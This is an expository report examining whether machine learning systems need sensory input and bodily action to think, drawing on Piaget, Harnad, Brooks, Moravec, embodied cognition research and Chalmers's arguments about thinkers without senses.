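# Whether machine learning systems need senses and movement to develop thinking

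## What the question asks

In the study of minds and machines, embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, through which a system senses its surroundings and acts on them. A human infant spends many months looking, grasping and crawling before it can follow an argument or make a plan. The language models that now prove theorems and write software had no comparable period. They are neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights) that learned chiefly by predicting text.

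The dispute over whether thought requires senses is much older than machine learning. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, traces it from Aristotle, who held that the soul never thinks without an image, to Descartes, who held that the pure intellect works independently of the senses. In the twentieth century, the psychologist Jean Piaget made sensing and moving the first stage of a child's intellectual growth, and in 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the "symbol grounding problem" of how the symbols inside a computer could come to mean anything. Some researchers now expect that a machine will have to go through something like Piaget's first stage. Others think that a machine can skip it by learning from text, because people with bodies have already written down what they found out. Part of the disagreement is about words, since the two camps often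 mean different things by "thinking", "embodiment" and "needed".

### Thinking

This report defines thinking by what it does, which is drawing inferences, making plans and solving unfamiliar problems. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine with the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It defines deduction as reaching a conclusion that the premises guarantee, induction as discovering the rule behind a phenomenon, and planning as devising a sequence of actions to reach a goal. The problems must be unfamiliar because a program that stores the answer to every question in an exam can pass without inferring anything.

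*Reasoning and Argumentation* (Mercier, 2025) reports a common, stricter definition of reasoning as a private mental act of weighing reasons for a conclusion. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes philosophical accounts that go further and require the reasoner to take the premises as justifying the conclusion. On such accounts, language models do not reason if they have no beliefs, even if they can prove theorems, and it isn't obvious that giving them cameras and arms would change that. Defining reasoning by its function has the advantage that we can test whether the cameras and arms make a difference.

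Even so, the choice of functions can decide the answer in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues start from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew from about a century of test scores, and they deliberately leave out motor skill and touch, since they want to measure the mind and not its sensors. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which proposes a framework for interpreting the performance of AI systems, starts from the same theory and scores a system's generality like this:

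$$G = 0.5 \times \text{(average cognitive score)} + 0.5 \times \text{(sensorimotor score)}$$

"Sensorimotor" means involving sensing and movement together, each affecting the other. Under this formula, a system with perfect marks in mathematics, language, visual reasoning and fluid reasoning but no sensorimotor ability gets half marks. The 0.5 is part of a definition rather than an empirical finding. If movement is half of intelligence by definition, a machine that cannot move must fall short, and no experiment could show otherwise.

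The narrower definition of thinking, which leaves out movement, has a precedent in Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed messages alone. Pothos and Widdows recount in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) that the test deliberately separated physical from intellectual capacities, but they count embodiment among the ingredients of the highest human achievements. They could still be right under the narrower definition, though they would have to show that movement contributes to inference and planning.

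### Embodiment and grounding

"Embodiment" covers three things that engineers can supply separately: receiving sensory data such as images, sound or pressure; acting and then observing what the action changed; and having a physical body, with a weight, a shape and parts that wear out. A model that trains on recorded video receives sensory data but never acts. A program that learns a video game by pressing the buttons acts and observes the results, but any body it has exists only on the screen. A factory arm that replays a stored movement with its sensors switched off has a physical body, but it receives no sensory data and can't observe what its movements change. So if an experiment finds that video improves a model's reasoning, that result does not support building robots.

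Newen and Gallagher (2026) draw a related philosophical distinction in *4E Cognition*. They call a mental ability weakly embodied if it consists partly of the kind of brain activity typical of sensing and moving, and strongly embodied if it also consists partly of bodily features outside the brain. One of their examples of a bodily feature that shapes perception is the position of the eyes. The visual fields of a person's two eyes overlap by roughly 135 degrees, and people judge depth well within that overlap. A horse's visual fields overlap by only 65 to 80 degrees but together cover almost everything around the animal. A machine could have a software counterpart of the brain activity without having a body, but it would need at least a simulated body to have a counterpart of the eye position.

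Grounding is the connection between a symbol or internal state and the thing in the world that it stands for, as "Paris" stands for the city. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, call this referential grounding and distinguish it from sensorimotor grounding, in which a word such as "football" is linked to the feel of kicking and the look of a pitch. Those links join one internal state to another but don't establish how either connects to actual footballs, so adding a camera to a machine does not by itself ground its words.

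### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through many layers of arithmetic, which combine each vector with information from earlier tokens. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, where "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

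In the first stage, pretraining, the correct answer is always available, because somebody has already written the text. The training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that really came next and computes a loss, a number that is large when the model gave the right token a low probability:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\ldots,w_t)$$

Here $w_1,\ldots,w_t$ are the tokens so far, $w_{t+1}$ is the true next token, $p$ is the probability the model gave it, and $T$ is the number of positions in the average. If the next word is "all", the loss at that position is −log 0.44, or about 0.82 in natural logarithms. If it is "that", the loss is about 2.53. The program then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next stretch of text. It often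 repeats this through trillions of words.

Prediction of this sort can teach a model more than spelling and grammar. From Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The room wasn't just big it was enormous", a model could learn that "enormous" describes a greater size than "big". Other sentences could teach it arithmetic or the names of authors. A text-only model is one trained only on text, with no images, sound or robot data.

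Pretraining produces a system that continues text plausibly but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of instructions with good responses (using the same loss) and then by reward. In one version of reward training, people compare two responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In another, which *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* lists for verifiable tasks, the reward depends on whether the answer passes a check. For example, the model might produce several attempts at a mathematics problem, a program marks them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Mueller and Gao (2026), in *Post-training*, describe reinforcement learning, the general name for training by reward, as learning from experience instead of copying the training data. In the mathematics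 case, that experience is limited to producing text and receiving a mark, but the model is no longer only imitating what people wrote.

This matters for the common argument that language models merely predict the next word and so cannot reason, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. The argument leaves out the later training, and the objective that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does. Rejecting this argument doesn't show that any model reasons, because showing that requires testing the trained model.

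A multimodal model takes in images as well as text, and sometimes sound or video. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the basic method, which is to encode pictures and text as vectors in a single space. One way to train such an encoding is to have the model predict whether an image and a caption occurred together in the data. A photograph of a dog and the words "a dog" then end up close to each other. In a common design, software cuts the picture into small squares, converts each square into a vector and places these vectors in the same sequence as those of the text, so that later layers can process both together. Such a model receives sensory data, or something close to it, but does not control where the camera is pointed.

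### Four meanings of "needed"

The claim that thinking needs senses or movement may mean that they are part of what thinking is. Newen and Gallagher explain this kind of claim with the example of a car. A motor is part of what makes something a car, but fuel is not, because a car with an empty tank is still a car. The claim may instead mean that human children must go through a sensorimotor stage before they can think, or that any learner must, including a machine. Or it may mean only that senses and movement help, by reducing the time or data that learning takes.

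It is easy to slide from the claim about children to the claim about all learners. Chalmers keeps the two apart, and points out that Aristotle and Aquinas did as well: both thought that human beings cannot think without having had senses, and both thought that angels can. Chalmers knows of no human being who has lacked every sense from birth, the bodily senses included, but finds it very likely that such a person would never develop the ability to think. Suppose that is right. It would come close to settling the matter for children and leave it open for machines, because the cause might lie in how a living brain grows, and a neural network gets its weights in another way. (Chalmers goes on to argue that thinkers without senses are possible in principle.)

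A text-only model that could think would refute the claim that all learners need senses and movement. It would also refute the claim that sensing is part of thinking, unless text input counts as a sense. It would not show whether children need senses and movement, or whether pictures would have made the model's training more efficient. The model's thinking may still depend on the senses of the people who wrote its text, but that would support only the weaker claim that somebody must have sensed the world, not that the machine must. A text-only model that failed to think would prove less than one that succeeded, because it might have failed from being too small or having too little memory.

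Evidence that senses and movement help thinking is the easiest kind to find and to overrate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* cites a 2005 finding by Martin and Schwartz that children are better at working out a quarter of eight when they can handle pieces of a pie than when they only look at them. This doesn't show that anyone needs to handle objects in order to divide.

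The answer may also depend on what the system is thinking about. In *Do Language Models Require Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, Chalmers (2023) argues that a system without senses could think about mathematics and logic but could not fully understand redness or how to ride a bicycle.

### What three machines could learn about "heavy"

Three examples to compare are a model trained only on books, one trained only on silent video, and a robot arm that can lift things.

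The book model can learn that "heavy" is the opposite of "light", that lead is heavier than cork of the same size, that weight is mass times the strength of gravity, and that moving a piano on a staircase takes several people. It can also learn that people call rain and hearts heavy, which lifting things would not teach it. But the riddle about whether a kilogram of metal weighs more than a kilogram of feathers is so common in print that a model might still answer that they weigh the same after someone has changed one of the quantities. Millière and Buckner, citing Zečević and colleagues (2023), report that models able to solve advanced mathematics problems can still fail on variations of such trick questions. People have bodies and still fall for the original riddle, so these failures hardly prove that a body would have prevented them.

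The video model can learn things that writers seldom record, such as how far a shelf sags under a load, how a person leans back when carrying a full bucket, and how a bowling ball dents a mattress. It could then predict which of two suitcases is fuller by watching travellers carry them, though it could be wrong if an actor pretended that an empty suitcase was heavy. If two sealed boxes look identical and nobody on film ever touches them, no amount of footage will show which is heavier.

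The robot can lift both and measure the force its motors need. This is an intervention, which means changing something oneself and observing the result. The robot can also learn at what load its grip slips, and that an object heavy for its own arm may be light for a bigger one. A simulated arm could learn much of this too if the simulator got the physics right, so the benefit seems to come more from acting than from having a physical body. But the robot will not connect any of this with the word "heavy" until somebody supplies the word, and it cannot learn about a ship's weight by lifting one.

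Suppose all three have to plan how to load a van so that nothing crushes the china. If the boxes are labelled with their weights and someone types in the list, the book model may plan the load as well as anyone. Without labels, the book model lacks information about these particular boxes, while the video model can guess their weights from how the movers walked and the robot can pick them up. A person who had only the typed list, without the weights, would have the same problem as the book model.

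## The view that thinking grows out of perception and action

Babies spend much of their first year picking things up, shaking them, dropping them and watching the result. Many psychologists, roboticists and philosophers hold that reasoning grows out of this activity. On their view, people plan by imagining actions they first learned with their hands, so a machine that has never acted has no actions to imagine.

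### Piaget: from action to thought

Jean Piaget developed the most detailed version of this idea in the 1920s and 1930s, largely by watching his own three children. His basic unit is the scheme, a pattern of action such as sucking or grasping that an infant can repeat and apply to new things. An infant who grips a spoon the way it grips a finger is fitting the spoon to a scheme it already has, which Piaget called assimilation. If the spoon slips and the infant changes its grip, it is altering the scheme to fit the spoon, which he called accommodation. He thought these two processes drive all intellectual growth, including learning algebra.

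The sensorimotor stage lasts from birth to about two years, and Piaget divided it into six substages. In the first month the infant has little more than reflexes, which improve with practice. From about one to four months it repeats actions on its own body, such as bringing its thumb back to its mouth after first getting it there by chance. Piaget called this a circular reaction, because the result of the action prompts the infant to do it again. From about four to eight months the infant also repeats actions on outside objects, as when it shakes a rattle, hears the noise and shakes it again. Sheya and Smith (2010) point out how much a baby can learn from the rattle: how to control its arm, which movements bring the rattle into view, and which sights and sounds go with which movements.

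Between about eight and twelve months, the infant begins to use one scheme as the means to another, such as knocking a cushion aside to grasp the toy behind it. From twelve to eighteen months, the toddler experiments, dropping things from different positions to see how they fall. In the last substage, the child can work out a new action before trying it. Piaget's best-known example is his daughter Lucienne, at sixteen months, trying to get a chain out of a matchbox through a slit that was too narrow. She looked at the slit, opened and shut her mouth several times, wider each time, and then put her finger in the slit and pulled it open. Piaget took the mouth movements to be thinking that still used the muscles, with Lucienne acting out the widening of the slit because she had no words for it.

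Over the same two years the child acquires object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when nobody can see them. Piaget's younger infants did not look for a toy once he had covered it. Slightly older infants did look, but they made what psychologists call the A-not-B error. Smith and Gasser (2005) describe the usual test in *The Development of Embodied Cognition*. An experimenter hides a toy under a lid at place A, and the infant finds it there several times. The experimenter then hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of three to five seconds, infants of eight to ten months reach for A again, while infants older than twelve months reach for B. Piaget argued that the younger infant has not yet separated the object from its own action, so that the toy is still "the thing I get by reaching over there". Smith and Gasser add that infants tend to stop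 making the error when they begin to move around by themselves, and that they stop earlier if experimenters have put them in walkers.

Piaget used the idea of operations to explain how logic develops from these beginnings. An operation is an action that a child can carry out and undo in thought, and that fits into a system with other such actions. A four-year-old who sees someone spread out a row of coins will often say that there are now more. At about seven, the child can imagine pushing the coins back together, and so understands that the number has stayed the same. Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, call this understanding a physical prototype for the more abstract operations of arithmetic. From about eleven, on Piaget's account, children can perform operations on hypotheses as well as on things.

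Piaget also argued that even pure mathematics comes from action. He liked to tell of a mathematician who, as a small boy, counted a row of pebbles and got ten, counted them from the other end and got ten, then put them in a circle and got ten again. The boy had discovered that a sum does not depend on the order of counting. Pebbles have a weight and a colour, but no order until somebody arranges them, so Piaget concluded that the boy had learned something about his own actions of ordering and counting.

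It is a good argument for learning by doing, but less clearly one for having a body. A program could also order and count the items in a typed list, going forwards, backwards and from the middle, and make the same discovery.

Luo and colleagues report that results varied so much on the ages at which abilities appear that even researchers sympathetic to Piaget's theory largely gave up its idea of distinct stages. Luo and colleagues think the theory's broader claim has held up, that children first learn simple abilities for dealing with the physical world and build more abstract ones on top of them.

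### Six lessons from babies

The psychologist Linda Smith and the computer scientist Michael Gasser turned this tradition into advice for engineers. Their embodiment hypothesis is that intelligence emerges as an agent interacts with its environment through sensing and moving. They draw six lessons from babies: an intelligent machine should have several senses, develop in steps, live in a physical world, be free to explore, grow up among people, and learn a language.

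They argue that having several senses is useful because each can train the others without a teacher. When a baby turns an apple in its hand, the look and feel of the apple change together. Transparent objects are confusing because their look doesn't match their feel in the usual way. Nine-month-olds who see a toy inside a clear box tend to reach straight at it and hit the wall, though they can find the opening in an opaque box. In work that was unpublished in 2005, Titzer, Thelen and Smith gave eight-month-olds either clear or opaque buckets to play with at home and tested them at nine months. The babies with clear buckets quickly found the opening in the clear box, and the others failed.

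Smith and Gasser conclude that the babies learned through touch what a solid transparent surface looks like. They may be right, but the babies with opaque buckets had missed both seeing and touching the clear containers, so the comparison does not separate the effect of touching from that of looking.

Developing in steps matters because each new skill changes what a baby can learn from. Reaching lets a baby find out which objects squeak, and crawling lets it choose where to see the room from. Smith and Gasser also cite early neural networks that failed to learn a task from all the data at once but succeeded when the examples went from easy to hard. Language models have since learned grammar from text in largely random order, so learning doesn't always require an easy-to-hard order, though it may save effort.

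The lesson about the physical world is that a body and its surroundings can do some of what one might expect a mind to do. Some two-legged machines can walk without a program for walking, because their legs swing like coupled pendulums. Toddlers use the space around them similarly. Suppose an experimenter lets a child play with one object on the right side of a table and another on the left, clears the table, draws the child's attention to the empty right side and says "dax". The child will take "dax" to be the name of the object that was on the right. The child doesn't have to reason about what the speaker meant, because it can link both the object and the word to the same place.

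Exploration lets babies find problems that nobody set them. If an experimenter ties a ribbon from a three-month-old's ankle to a mobile, the baby discovers within minutes that kicking makes the mobile move, and kicks more. Other people add structure to this exploration. Smith and Gasser describe a parent showing a child a toy tape measure and drawing out the word "pull" to match the pulling.

Smith and Gasser's last lesson, about language, fits least well with the other five. They think that words change what a child can compute. Because a word's sound is unrelated to how the thing looks, words can separate concepts that a child would otherwise confuse, and the child can combine them in new ways. They even suggest that people may owe their ability to plan, reason logically and do mathematics to words, because each word acts as a pointer to a concept. A defender of text-only models could accept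 this and add that a language model simply starts with the last lesson. Smith and Gasser would presumably answer that a pointer is useless without a concept to point to, and that babies get those concepts from the other five.

### The argument from evolution

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar argument about species in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and in a 1991 article on intelligence without representation. In his timeline, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago, insects 450 million, primates 120 million, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million. Agriculture followed 19,000 years ago and writing less than 5,000. Some of these dates differ from current estimates, but not by enough to affect the argument. About 87 percent of the history of life had passed before insects appeared, and humans have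 existed for less than 0.1 percent of it.

Brooks inferred that language, expert knowledge and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move about, sense its surroundings and stay alive. He therefore wanted engineers to begin with simple but complete systems, such as robotic insects, and treat mobility, vision and survival as the foundation for intelligence, according to University at Buffalo's *Brooks* (2003). The robots would "use the world as its own model", meaning they would keep looking at their surroundings instead of consulting a stored description.

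Hans Moravec, also a roboticist, had described a related puzzle, now known as Moravec's paradox, in *Mind Children* (1988). Engineers had found it comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Moravec's explanation was that perception and movement have been evolving for up to a billion years, so people do these things superbly and without noticing. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people find it hard because they are not yet very good at it. He also believed that deliberate reasoning is a thin surface layer of human thought that works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it.

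Moravec's paradox is in tension with his claim that reasoning is a veneer over sensorimotor knowledge. A checkers program that beats adults is reasoning, in a narrow way, without any such knowledge. The easier such programs are to build, the harder it is to maintain that reasoning depends on it. Moravec could reply that checkers is a small closed world and that only reasoning about the open world depends on sensorimotor knowledge. But the paradox alone doesn't show this, and we need to know how general a machine's reasoning can become without the abilities of a one-year-old.

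Another problem with Brooks's timeline is that the time an ability took to evolve is a poor measure of its difficulty. Much of the time before animals appeared went into the chemistry of cells, which no robot needs. Eyes evolved independently dozens of times, while human language, as far as anyone knows, evolved once. One could as easily conclude that language is the hard part and that it evolved by a rare accident.

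A better evolutionary argument than the timeline identifies an older ability that reasoning could have built on. Signals from the eyes and limbs take time to reach the brain, so an animal that waited for them before correcting a movement would always be late. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, describe the brain's solution, a forward model that predicts what the senses will register. An animal could also use this model to predict the result of a movement it has not made, which would be a simple kind of planning. Schilling and Risse (2025), in *Cognition in motion*, likewise trace the evolution of cognition to internal models that developed within loops of sensing and moving.

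### Words, meanings and the senses

Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem does not depend on how thinking arose. In 1990 he asked his readers to imagine learning Chinese as a second language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. They would look up one string of characters and find only more strings, never learning what any of them meant. An adult might still manage it by drawing on a first language and knowledge of the world, as scholars have done to decipher ancient scripts. So Harnad then asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a *first* language from the dictionary alone. He thought a computer that manipulates symbols purely by their shape is in that position.

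Harnad's proposed solution begins with the senses. The learner stores something like copies of what it sees, works out which features distinguish horses from other things, and attaches the word "horse" to whatever has those features. It does the same for "stripes". Someone can then tell the learner that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and it can recognise a zebra the first time it sees one. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn to pick out the features.

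The zebra example makes Harnad's theory more believable, but it also reduces how much sensory contact the theory requires. If a learner who knows what "horse" means can learn "zebra" from a description, only a base vocabulary needs direct contact with the senses, and the learner could get everything else from words. Understanding meaning is also different from thinking, since a pocket calculator adds correctly without understanding what seven is. If thinking is drawing inferences and making plans, Harnad's argument counts against a machine's ability to think only if ungrounded symbols eventually lead it to wrong inferences.

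Theories of concepts offer a reason to think that machine learning systems would need senses and movement to develop thinking. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) and *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999) that people understand abstract things in terms of bodily experience. People say that prices rise, that theories need support, and that a marriage is at a crossroads. Lakoff and Johnson thought that people also reason about abstract things the way they reason about physical ones. If a coin is in a purse and the purse is in a bag, the coin is in the bag. In the same way, if Socrates is in the class of humans, and that class is inside the class of mortals, then Socrates is a mortal. On their account, the logic of classes is the logic of containers, which babies learn by filling and emptying boxes.

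In 1999, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou similarly proposed that thinking about a car partly re-runs the brain activity involved in seeing, hearing and driving one. He extended this to concepts as abstract as truth. Suppose a friend says there is a balloon above a cloud. You simulate the scene, then look up and check whether the simulation fits what you see. Barsalou thought the basic concept of truth comes from experiences of fit, and the concept of falsity from failures to fit.

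Some experiments connect concepts with movement. In one that Smith and Gasser describe, adults pressed a button to indicate whether a picture showed a pitcher. They were faster when the "yes" button was on the same side as the handle, as if seeing the handle had prepared them to reach for it. But they also recognised the pitcher when the button was on the other side. The result is evidence that recognition and reaching interact in people, but it leaves open whether recognition requires reaching.

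A similar doubt applies to the container theory. If A is inside B and B is inside C, then A is inside C. "Taller than", "ancestor of" and "earlier than" follow the same rule, and people often write about all of these relations. Children may well first meet the rule through boxes, but it can also be found in text about other relations.

### What the view's advocates ask for now

Today's advocates agree that text is not enough, but they disagree about what to add. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on an August 2025 workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence but may not be sufficient. Their definition of embodiment allows simulated bodies, provided that the system is autonomous, senses and acts on its surroundings in a continuing loop, and keeps an identity over time. They call for realistic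 simulated worlds, bodies and controllers that are designed together, and systems that keep learning throughout their lives.

Fellous and colleagues argue for embodiment mainly because the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. They also describe intelligence broadly as adaptive behaviour that allows an organism to learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment. This description excludes a program that proves theorems but does not reproduce. They suggest that embodiment may be the key to moving from *simulated* general intelligence, which language models may already show, to *actual* general intelligence. If we judge thinking by what it does, it is hard to see what this step would add, because a simulated proof, if it is valid, is a real proof.

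One participant, the neuroscientist Joe Paton, asks how a language model could understand the word "grasp" if it has never grasped anything. He proposes training models under the demands that animals faced, such as acting in real time and learning from few examples. Another, the computer scientist Christopher Kanan, thinks "artificial general intelligence" now covers two different goals. He expects language models with software tools to become something like the ship's computer in *Star Trek*, which can answer almost any question and has no goals of its own. He thinks human-like intelligence will also need continual learning, the ability to simulate outcomes without describing them in words, and some form of embodiment.

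In a paper published in *Neuron* in April 2026, Kadambi and colleagues, a team led from the University of Southern California, say they think most of the field is giving machines the wrong kind of embodiment, or only one of the two kinds that humans have. Robots and game-playing agents have external embodiment, meaning that they interact with the world. Humans also have internal embodiment, meaning that they continually sense hunger, temperature and fatigue, and must keep such states within narrow limits to stay alive. The team argues that these signals shape memory, attention and the understanding of other people. When someone at dinner asks where the salt is, a guest works out what the speaker wants, where the salt is relative to the guest's own hand, and how to pass it.

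Their main example of what current models lack comes from the point-light display, a test in which about a dozen dots mark the joints of a human body. Gemini 2.0 described one as a constellation. Later Gemini models did much better on the upright figure, but every model the team showed, the latest from October 2025, failed when the figure was turned by 20 degrees. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'* attributes human success on this test to a lifetime of bodily experience. It also says that newborns can pass the test, though they have had little time to gain such experience. Gemini also improved between versions without being given a body.

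The team's proposal is more modest than the word "body" suggests. McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world*, reports that the team does not want to copy human neurobiology, and UCLA Health describes persistent signals that track things like uncertainty, processing load and confidence. Engineers could try adding those signals to a text-only model. The harder version is a simulated agent with energy and temperature levels, which must sometimes rest or look for food even when this interferes with its assigned task. The team expects such internal constraints to make systems safer as well as more capable. It remains unclear how much an "energy" variable would achieve if the system lost nothing when its energy ran out.

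Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science, argues in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025) that adding cameras and microphones to language models will not give them general intelligence. Developers often train separate modules for text, images and actions and then join them, which he thinks breaks the connections that a concept needs. He proposes using one perception system for text, images and video, and one action system for writing, grasping and walking, so that specialised skills emerge as the agent interacts with its environment. His definition of general intelligence includes repairing a car and untying a knot, tasks that fairly obviously require some kind of physical understanding.

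A person rejects the sentence "The fridge is in the apple" because they know that fridges are bigger than apples. Spiegel suggests that a language model might instead reject it with a special rule of grammar that permits "apple" before "is in" and "fridge" after it, but not the reverse. With enough rules like this, the model would appear to know about sizes while knowing only about words. But the rules for 10,000 nouns would have to cover about 100 million ordered pairs, whereas 10,000 approximate sizes would settle most of them. Spiegel himself thinks that if a model can predict text with something easier to learn than a model of the world, it probably will. In this case, approximate sizes seem easier to learn than the rules.

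Other advocates use "embodied" so broadly that a system hardly needs a body to qualify. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position*, call embodied AI the necessary next step towards general intelligence. They count an internet router as embodied if it senses network traffic, acts on it and learns from the result.

In China the view has government support. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a nationwide move towards AI in robots, drones and vehicles as a path to general intelligence, while leading American and European companies concentrate on language models and their multimodal variants. In the Chinese view, intelligence develops through interaction between body, brain and environment, and the body may be virtual. National and local policy has led to large innovation centres with links to universities and technology firms. Robots are useful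 whether or not they lead to general intelligence, so this investment is weak evidence that anyone finds the theory persuasive.

### From "first in us" to "first in any learner"

Put together, the case looks like this:

1. In children and in evolution, perception and action came before reasoning.
2. Human reasoning reuses what perception and action provide, such as the idea of a lasting object and the ability to predict what an action will do.
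3. No learner could reason in a general way without these things.
4. A learner can get them only by sensing and acting for itself.
5. Therefore any learner, including a machine, must sense and act before it can reason in a general way.

The first premise is well established, and the second has some support. But both are about humans and other animals, while the third and fourth are about every possible learner. Many advocates go straight from the first two premises to the conclusion.

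Perception and action could develop before thinking without being necessary for it. Speech came before writing in human history, and most children learn to speak before they read. If coming first made something necessary, a machine would have to learn to listen before it could learn to read, but language models learned to read without hearing speech.

The need to survive also explains why perception and movement came first in animals, whether or not reasoning depends on them. Every ancestor of a reasoning animal had to find food and avoid predators, so reasoning could not have evolved before those abilities. People supply a machine's electricity, so it does not need to perceive or move to keep running and can develop in a different order.

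Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, describes human intelligence as a sample of one and proposes counting something as a requirement only if a system could not be generally intelligent without it. By that standard, the observation that every agreed example of intelligence has a body does not show that a body is required, since until recently every agreed example was also made of cells. Luo and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their own theory, which is that language models need not acquire abilities in the same order as children if quite different mechanisms can produce robust reasoning.

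The best defence of the step leaves history aside and considers the task. Anything that plans has to predict what would happen if it did one thing and not another, whether it is moving an arm or a chess piece. On this defence, babies and evolution began with acting because predicting the consequences of actions is the part of the problem that the rest of thinking uses, and any other learner would face the same problem. Acting is also an unusually good way to learn such predictions. An agent that is wrong about where the table is will bump into it, and an agent that doesn't know whether a box is heavy can pick it up. Octopuses offer a little independent support. Their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, and they too became good at solving problems with bodies that sense and act. (They also had to eat, so the simpler explanation covers them as well.)

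This defence makes the third premise quite plausible, since a general reasoner probably needs to know that objects persist and that actions have consequences. The defence gives much less support to the fourth, because the learner might get this knowledge from somebody else's experience. Luo and colleagues in effect accept the third premise and reject the fourth. They think language models lack the basic grasp of objects, space and number that children have, but they propose to supply it by training multimodal models on large amounts of artificial data, without giving the models bodies.

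Harnad's dictionary argument is the strongest support for the fourth premise, because it implies that no amount of text could provide the first meanings. But it concerns what words mean to the learner. To extend it to thinking, an advocate would have to name inferences that a learner without those meanings is bound to get wrong, and show that more text would not correct them.

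## The view that text is enough

Defenders of text-only models can deny that general reasoning depends on what babies learn by sensing and acting, or they can say that a model can learn the same things by reading. Companies have invested heavily on the basis of the second answer. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) describes this investment as a bet that a model could become superhuman just by learning enough of the patterns in language. Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist, thinks it will take more than language.

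Whether anything could think without senses is a question about what is possible, so a philosopher can try to answer it without testing any models. It is separate from the question of whether today's models think.

### Thinkers without senses

In January 2023 Chalmers gave an address to the American Philosophical Association on what he calls the sense-thought thesis, which holds that, necessarily, anything that thinks at a given time could sense at that time or earlier. "Or earlier" allows for someone who has lost every sense but still thinks. Chalmers defines a sense broadly, which makes the thesis hard to refute. A system has one if it takes in information from outside, has sensory experiences, or represents things in a picture-like way. The bodily senses count, and he says his arguments against the thesis work just as well against one about sensing and moving together.

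The mere possibility of a being that thinks but has never had senses or even mental imagery would refute the thesis. Chalmers calls such a being a pure thinker. The classic near-example is the floating man of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. The man comes into existence fully formed in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that they can't feel each other. Avicenna held that the man would still affirm that he exists. But the man isn't a pure thinker, because he has working eyes and skin even though he isn't using them.

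Chalmers imagines an AI system with no inputs or outputs at all. It starts by judging that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes. Euclid's proof of this doesn't refer to anything seen or touched. It multiplies together the primes in any finite list and adds one, and the result has a prime factor that isn't on the list. Chalmers argues that we can conceive of such a system, and that what we can conceive of is possible unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

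The argument could fail if thinking has a hidden essence. People could once conceive of water without hydrogen, but chemists discovered that all water contains it. Scientists might similarly discover that all thinking is at bottom a process that requires senses. The imagined system would then be doing something else, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He replies that a system that meets all the ordinary conditions for thinking does think, and that schminking would be just about as good anyway. He is clearly right about the second point if we judge thinking by what it does.

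Chalmers then considers five theories of what the hidden essence of thinking might be. He accepts that each may be true of some thinking, but his opponents' argument requires one to be true of all thinking.

| Theory | What thinking partly consists of | Why Chalmers doubts it covers all thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Concept empiricism | Sensory experience or representation | Plausible for "red", much less so for "two" |
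| Externalism | Relations to the surroundings | Plausible for "water", but two plus two seems thinkable without them |
| Extended mind | Active use of outside tools | The usual argument assumes that some thinking happens without tools |
| Embodied mind | Processes in the body | Recent reviews support the claim only for some thinking |
| Enactive mind | Bodily movement | Arithmetic may need mental actions, but hardly movements |

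Even Lawrence Barsalou, who holds that human concepts re-run sensory experience, allows that an AI system might have concepts of another kind.

Conceivability is a shaky guide, as the primes themselves illustrate. Someone who had never met Euclid's proof might find a largest prime perfectly conceivable. Chalmers calls his own arguments quick and far from conclusive. But on a definition of thinking by function, there is a shorter route to part of his conclusion. Programs without cameras or limbs have been proving theorems since the 1950s, so some narrow thinking needs neither vision nor movement. (They did receive typed input, which counts as a sense on Chalmers's generous definition.)

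The argument is weaker on how a thinker could come about. A pure thinker, as described, could have had all its concepts from its first moment. So even if pure thinkers are possible, a system might not be able to *learn* to think without senses, and Piaget's followers care about learning.

### What text adds, and what it leaves out

Chalmers thinks a pure thinker, one with no senses, could have quite rich thoughts. Besides mathematics and logic, it could think about causes, laws and itself, and wonder whether something outside it causes its thoughts. It could not fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful". It could understand space as mathematics but perhaps not as people experience it. It could not think about Barack Obama, because nothing connects it to him.

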